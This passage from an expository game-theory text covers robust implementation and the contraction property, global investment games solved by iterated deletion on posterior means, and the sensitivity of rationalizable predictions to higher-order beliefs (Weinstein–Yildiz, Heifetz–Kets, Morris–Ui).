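If γ is 1/(I − 1) or more, agents of different types can have beliefs that make them indistinguishable. Take three agents and γ = 1/2, and suppose that an agent with type theta_i is certain that both others have type 1 − theta_i. The agent's value is then theta_i + 1/2 × 2 × (1 − theta_i) = 1, whatever theta_i is. All types with such beliefs rank the outcomes the same way, so deletion cannot separate them in any mechanism. The planner can therefore never rely on deletion if the agents have identical interests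 (γ = 1), although honesty is an equilibrium under any efficient rule.

When the weights differ between pairs of agents, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of their absolute values must be below 1. Bergemann and Morris call the general requirement the *contraction property*. They study environments where a single number summarises how everyone's types affect an agent's preferences, and those preferences change in a regular way as the number rises. They prove that additional messages cannot replace the contraction property in these environments. If the rule responds to every agent's type and some mechanism implements it for every possible belief, the direct mechanism does too. Whitmeyer's example, in which an extra message made the game solvable, lies outside this class of environments.

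In 2001, Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely found the same limit on interdependence for auctions, using weak dominance. According to Bergemann and Morris, Chung and Ely needed weak dominance only because honesty was not strictly best in those auctions.

The public-good mechanism also works when agents know only their posterior means, provided that their signals are independent. Agent i's best report is then

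r_i = m_i + γ Σ E[theta_j − r_j].

Even if agent i suspects that r_j depends on theta_j in ways the signals don't explain, theta_j still averages m_j after any signal s_j, so the expected error is m_j minus the average report. The payoff also contains theta_i × Σ r_j, but agent i cannot affect this term, so a suspected link between theta_i and the other reports doesn't change agent i's choice of report either. The largest surviving distance between r_i and m_i therefore shrinks by the same factor in each round. If γ is below 1/(I − 1), only honest reporting of posterior means survives in either model.

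## An investment game solved by deletion on posterior means

In the harbour game, theta_i multiplies a term that depends only on firm i's own action. Posterior means are safe to use with iterated deletion when payoffs have this form. Now suppose that both projects have the same value, theta, which neither firm knows. A firm that invests gets theta if its neighbour also invests and theta - 1 if its neighbour waits. A firm that waits gets 0. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) introduced games of this kind, in which each player observes the payoffs with noise. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) added a public signal and solved the game using posterior means.

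### From two signals to one number

Both firms read a public forecast y, and each firm also commissions a private survey x_i. Given the forecast, theta is normally distributed with mean y and precision α, where precision means 1 divided by the variance. The survey equals theta plus independent normal noise with precision β. Firm i's posterior mean weights the two signals by their precisions:

m_i = (αy + βx_i)/(α + β).

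The posterior mean alone is not a sufficient type. If both precisions are 1, a firm with y = 0 and x_i = 1 has a posterior mean of 1/2, and so does a firm with y = 1 and x_i = 0. But the first firm expects its neighbour's posterior mean to be 1/4, and the second expects it to be 3/4. We therefore solve the game separately for each forecast y. With y fixed, each posterior mean comes from only one survey result, so the reduction doesn't merge any signals.

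The reduction still replaces a shared, unknown theta with two known values, m_1 and m_2, which have a correlation of β/(α + β). This is harmless because firm i's expected payoff from investing is

m_i − (probability that the neighbour waits)

in both models. The result would be different if a firm received theta only when both firms invested. Suppose that both precisions are 1, y is 1/2 and the neighbour invests when its posterior mean is above 1/2. A firm with a posterior mean of 1/2 would expect to receive 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 in the reduced model. In the original it would expect 0.41, because the neighbour tends to invest when theta is high.

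### Deleting from both ends

A firm with a posterior mean above 1 gains by investing even if its neighbour waits, so the first round of deletion rules out waiting for that firm. The same round rules out investing for a firm with a posterior mean below 0, which loses by investing even if its neighbour invests.

In the second round, the most pessimistic forecast still allowed is that the neighbour invests only if its posterior mean is above 1. Firm i believes that the neighbour's posterior mean is normally distributed with

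mean (αy + βm_i)/(α + β) and variance β(α + 2β)/(α + β)³.

With both precisions equal to 1 and y = 1/2, a firm with m_i = 0.734 thinks that its neighbour's posterior mean is 0.617 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.612. The probability that it is below 1 is 0.734, so investing is worth exactly 0 under the most pessimistic forecast. Any firm with a higher posterior mean invests. By symmetry, any firm below 0.266 waits. Later rounds repeat the calculation with the new limits:

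| Round | Firms that must wait | Firms that must invest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m_i below 0 | m_i above 1 |
| 2 | below 0.266 | above 0.734 |
| 3 | below 0.386 | above 0.614 |
| 4 | below 0.444 | above 0.556 |
| 5 | below 0.473 | above 0.527 |

The limits converge to 1/2 from both sides, so a firm invests if its posterior mean is above 1/2 and waits if it is below.

### The cutoff equation

Deletion stops at a cutoff k if a firm with posterior mean k is indifferent when its neighbour also uses the cutoff k. This firm expects its neighbour's posterior mean to be below k by α(k − y)/(α + β). Dividing by the standard deviation gives √γ × (k − y), where

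γ = α²(α + β)/(β(α + 2β)).

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The neighbour waits with probability Φ(√γ(k − y)), and the firm is indifferent if this probability equals k:

k = Φ(√γ(k − y)).

Every solution gives an equilibrium. Deletion from above stops at the largest solution, and deletion from below stops at the smallest. When there is only one solution, the game is therefore dominance-solvable, apart from a tie at the cutoff itself.

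The right-hand side is steepest at k = y, where its slope is √(γ/2π). If γ is at most 2π, or about 6.28, this slope is at most 1 and the equation has one solution for every y. If γ is larger, there are several solutions for some values of y, including 1/2. The following table has y = 1/2 throughout:

| Public precision α | Private precision β | γ | Cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
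| 4 | 1 | 13.3 | 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.67 | 0.34, 0.5, 0.66 |

In the second row, deletion leaves a single action only for firms with posterior means below 0.05 or above 0.95. Both actions survive for the other firms, about 96% of the total. A firm invests about 98% of the time in the equilibrium with the lowest cutoff and about 2% of the time in the one with the highest.

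A precise forecast causes this problem because it concentrates posterior means around y. A firm whose posterior mean is well below y can be confident that its neighbour's is higher, so it wants to invest if it expects firms near y to invest. Similarly, a firm well above y wants to wait if it expects firms near y to wait. More precise surveys bring the neighbour's posterior mean closer to the firm's own, and in the third row they restore uniqueness. But improving both kinds of information can destroy uniqueness, because doubling both precisions doubles γ.

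Even when γ is above 2π, there may be only one equilibrium if the forecast y is clearly good or bad. With precisions of 4 and 1, several cutoffs exist only if y is between about 0.43 and 0.57. At y = 0.6 the only cutoff is about 0.02, and at y = 0.4 it is about 0.98. If α rises to 100, the range of y with several cutoffs widens to 0.03–0.97.

The forecast also has a disproportionate effect when the equilibrium is unique. With both precisions equal to 1, a firm needs a posterior mean of 0.72 to invest if y = 0 but only 0.28 if y = 1, although the posterior mean already incorporates the forecast. If the forecast falls slightly from y = 1/2, the survey must rise by about twice as much to keep a firm indifferent about investing, whereas an equal rise would keep the posterior mean unchanged. Morris and Shin call the ratio of these two rises the *publicity multiplier*. They suggest it could explain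 why financial markets appear to overreact to central bank announcements, since traders also learn what other traders have heard.

### Very precise surveys

As surveys become more precise while α stays fixed, γ tends to 0 and the cutoff tends to 1/2 whatever the forecast. In the limit, a firm at the cutoff thinks its neighbour is equally likely to invest or wait. Harsanyi and Selten had called an action *risk dominant* in symmetric games like this one if it is the better choice against such a neighbour. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two actions, iterated deletion forces players to follow the risk-dominance criterion as the noise vanishes.

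The outcome can be bad for both firms. If theta is 0.4 and this is common knowledge, one equilibrium has both firms investing and earning 0.4 each. With slightly noisy surveys and an uninformative forecast, both firms wait and earn nothing.

They wait even if they are almost sure that theta is positive and that their neighbour is almost sure of it too. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.006 and both surveys read 0.4. Each firm is at least 99% sure that theta exceeds 0.2, at least 99% sure that both firms are at least 99% sure of this, and so on for ten levels. If the sequence continued forever, theta exceeding 0.2 would be *common 99%-belief*, and investing could be an equilibrium. But Morris and Shin show that with an uninformative forecast, it is never common p-belief that theta exceeds any given number if p is above 1/2, because a firm whose survey reads exactly that number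 would think its neighbour's survey equally likely to read above or below it.

The number of rounds of deletion also depends on the noise. With both precisions equal to 1 and y = 1/2, four rounds are enough to show that a firm with a posterior mean of 0.6 will invest. With an uninformative forecast and survey noise of 0.01, the same conclusion takes more than 40 rounds. The actions that survive k rounds depend on k orders of belief, so the second prediction relies on much more information about what firms think their neighbours think.

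Uniqueness extends beyond two players and two actions. Morris and Shin report that Frankel, Morris and Pauzner found a unique outcome as noise vanishes in a large class of games with strategic complements. But in one of their examples, with two players and four actions, the outcome depends on the distribution of the noise, so a modeller would need to know that distribution even when the noise is almost too small to observe.

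### Small changes in beliefs about beliefs

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) showed in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* that this sensitivity is general. They started from situations where several actions survive deletion, such as when it is common knowledge that theta is 2/5, and asked what happens if the modeller knows the players' beliefs only approximately and up to some finite order.

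Suppose a firm is certain that theta is 2/5 and that its neighbour is certain theta is 6/5. Investing is dominant at 6/5, so the neighbour will invest, and therefore the firm invests too. A second firm that is certain that theta is 2/5 and that its neighbour has the first firm's beliefs also invests. The kth firm in this sequence has the same first k orders of belief as under common knowledge that theta is 2/5, but only investing survives deletion for it. If we start instead with a neighbour who is certain that theta is −2/5, only waiting survives.

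The result doesn't depend on these firms' mistakes about each other. Weinstein and Yildiz obtain both outcomes with common priors, using two versions of the electronic mail game. In the first, theta is 2/5 or −2/5 with equal probability. Firm 1 learns theta, and if it is 2/5, firm 1's computer sends a message to firm 2. The firms' computers then automatically confirm each message they receive, including confirmations, until one gets lost. Each message gets lost with probability 1/2.

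As in the earlier version of this game, deletion proceeds along a chain of types, here starting with a firm 1 that knows theta is −2/5. Every later type assigns probability 2/3 to facing the type before it. If that type waits, investing is worth at most 2/5 − 2/3 = −4/15, so every type waits. In the second version, theta is either 2/5 or 6/5. Investing is then worth at least 2/5 − 1/3 = 1/15, so every type invests. After 100 messages, the firms in both versions have the same first 100 orders of belief as firms with common knowledge that theta is 2/5.

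The theorem covers any game with finitely many players and actions in which each action is strictly dominant for some value of the unknown quantities. For any type from a finite model, any of its interim correlated rationalizable actions, and any order of beliefs, some type has almost the same beliefs up to that order and has that action as its only rationalizable one. If a type has only one rationalizable action, that action is also the only rationalizable one for all types with sufficiently similar beliefs.

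The prediction for a firm with a posterior mean of 0.6 therefore remains safe when both precisions are 1 and y is 1/2. But when deletion leaves several actions, small errors in high-order beliefs can overturn a prediction selected by an equilibrium refinement, such as choosing the equilibrium that both firms prefer. Only predictions that hold for every rationalizable strategy are robust to such errors.

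Firms may not play the risk-dominant outcome either, even when their surveys are very precise. Suppose that the standard deviation of the survey noise is ε and the variance of theta given the forecast is ε/√(2π), so that α = √(2π)/ε and β = 1/ε². As ε shrinks, posterior means put almost all their weight on the surveys, and beliefs at every order approach common knowledge of theta. But γ approaches π instead of 0, so the forecast still affects the cutoff, which tends to about 0.05 if y is 1 and about 0.95 if y is 0. When ε is small, two firms with surveys of 0.4 will therefore invest if y is 1 and wait if y is 0, though the forecast has almost no effect on either firm's estimate of theta.

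How worrying this is depends on which models count as close. In both versions of the electronic mail game, the prior probability that theta is 2/5 is only 1/2. In 1997, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris required nearby models to give the original payoffs a high prior probability. Under that requirement, waiting can still be the unique outcome of a nearby model, but investing cannot.

A modeller with a prior over the models can also make sharper predictions. If the electronic mail game is the true model, both firms have at least ten orders of knowledge that theta is 2/5 only about one time in 2,000. A modeller who initially thought common knowledge fairly likely, and then observes ten such orders, should therefore be almost certain that theta is common knowledge. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this point, and intend their result for situations with no earlier stage at which everybody agreed on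 a prior.

### Players who stop reasoning

The theorem also assumes that players form beliefs of every order and that this is common belief. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, slightly relax the assumption of common belief and reach a different conclusion.

In this version of the investment game, theta is 2 with probability p and −1 otherwise, so the posterior mean is 3p − 1. A player with *depth of reasoning* 1 has a belief about theta but none about the other player's beliefs, and regards any action by the other player as possible. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the posterior mean is between 0 and 1, and both actions are rationalizable and remain so after a small change in p.

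Suppose a player with depth 2 has similar beliefs about theta and thinks the other player is of the kind just described. This player cannot rule out either action by the other player, so both actions are rationalizable for this player too. We can repeat the argument until it reaches players who have unlimited depth, believe that others do, believe that others believe it, and so on up to any chosen order. Both actions survive for these players and for every player with sufficiently similar beliefs.

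Heifetz and Kets also describe a class of models in which every strict equilibrium is robust. A modeller needs a refinement to choose among these equilibria and make a sharp prediction, and can use one without worrying about small errors in beliefs. *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves a result for the investment game with private signals whose noise is small enough. Both actions can survive robustly, even for a player whose signal almost makes one of them dominant.

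Experiments support the idea that many people reason to only a few levels, but the conclusion depends on what those people expect from others. In much of the experimental literature, a first-level player expects the other player to choose each action with equal probability. Investing is then worth m_i − 1/2, so the first-level player has a single best action, the risk-dominant one, unless m_i is exactly 1/2. This would remove the multiplicity that the argument starts from.

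### A limit that the simple model misses

In the examples so far, small changes to the simple model select one of its equilibria. Morris and Ui give an example in which nearby games have a unique outcome that is not close to any of the simple model's Bayesian Nash equilibria.

Two players each choose a or b. Both get 1 if their actions match in the "same" state or differ in the "different" state, and both get 0 otherwise. The states are equally likely and each player has only one type. Every pair of actions therefore gives each player an expected payoff of 1/2, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

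The nearby game has an additional state, "start", in which action a is dominant for player 1 and player 2 wants to choose a different action from player 1. A counter n is 0 with probability ε, and each later number is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before it. The state is "start" if n is 0, "same" if n is odd and "different" if n is a positive even number. Player 1 knows when n is 0 but cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. Player 2 cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on.

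In each pair of numbers, the lower one has probability 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than 1/2, and this settles the player's choice:

| Player and possible numbers | What the player knows about the lower number | Surviving action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: 0 | a is dominant | a |
| Player 2: 0 or 1 | At 0, player 1 chooses a and player 2 wants to differ | b |
| Player 1: 1 or 2 | At 1, player 2 chooses b and matching pays | b |
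| Player 2: 2 or 3 | At 2, player 1 chooses b and differing pays | a |
| Player 1: 3 or 4 | At 3, player 2 chooses a and matching pays | a |

The pattern then repeats. The players match when n is odd and differ when n is even and positive, so each gets 1 whenever n is above 0. As ε shrinks, the probability each player assigns to each of the two main states approaches 1/2, as in the simple model, but the payoff approaches 1 instead of 1/2. The limit is a belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium of the simple model, like the one Ely and Pęski's players achieve with two coins. Here, however, iterated deletion forces the players to coordinate.

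The source of this coordination is not visible in the posterior means. Let theta be 1 in the "same" state and −1 in the "different" state. Except for types who think n might be 0, player 1's posterior mean is always ε/(2 − ε) and player 2's is always −ε/(2 − ε), or about 0.005 and −0.005 when ε = 0.01. If theta_i were fixed at these values, neither player could earn more than about 0.5025. As in the two-coin game, theta multiplies a function of both players' actions.

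Morris and Ui call a belief-invariant equilibrium *robust* if every nearby game has a belief-invariant equilibrium close to it. They find robust outcomes using a *potential*, a function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes action. If a game has a potential, the set of belief-invariant equilibria that maximise the potential's expected value is robust, meaning that every nearby game has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. In the example, the players' common payoff is a potential. No Bayesian Nash equilibrium reaches its highest expected value of 1, so none is robust.

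The investment game also has a potential, equal to theta times the number of firms that invest, minus 1 if at least one firm invests. Morris and Ui show that in games with strategic complements and a potential, a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is robust if it alone maximises the expected potential. In one numerical example of a similar game with finitely many signals, players always choose risk-dominant actions in the robust equilibrium, even though no signal makes either action dominant. But this criterion doesn't settle every case. With precisions of 4 and 1 and y = 1/2, the investment equilibria with cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.95 have the same expected potential, by symmetry.

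### Approximating other information structures

Simple information structures, in which each type has its own first-order belief, can approximate any other under a demanding definition of closeness. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* defines two structures as close if, with high probability, it is approximately common knowledge (common p-belief with p close to 1) that the players' beliefs are close under both. The paper proves that this is the least demanding definition under which equilibrium outcomes always change continuously with the information structure.

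The game with the counter fails this test as an approximation to the model with one type per player. When ε is small, n is usually large, and beliefs up to any given order are then close to those in the simple model. But a player at the edge of any range of large numbers thinks n is about as likely to be just outside the range as inside it. The other player, one step further in, is therefore unsure whether the first is confident that n is in the range, and so on through the whole range. The same reasoning rules out common p-belief in the investment game with precise surveys.

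A closer approximation keeps the chain but gives every type its own first-order belief. For example, we can let the ratio between successive numbers' probabilities vary slightly along the chain and stop at some large number. As long as lower numbers remain more likely, deletion works as before. The modeller can again label all but the first types by their posterior means, and theta stays uncertain. With ε near 0.01, covering 99% of cases takes about 460 numbers, or 230 types per player, and nearly all their posterior means are within about 0.01 of 0. Rounding these labels to 0 and merging the types would restore the simple model, in which deletion removes nothing.
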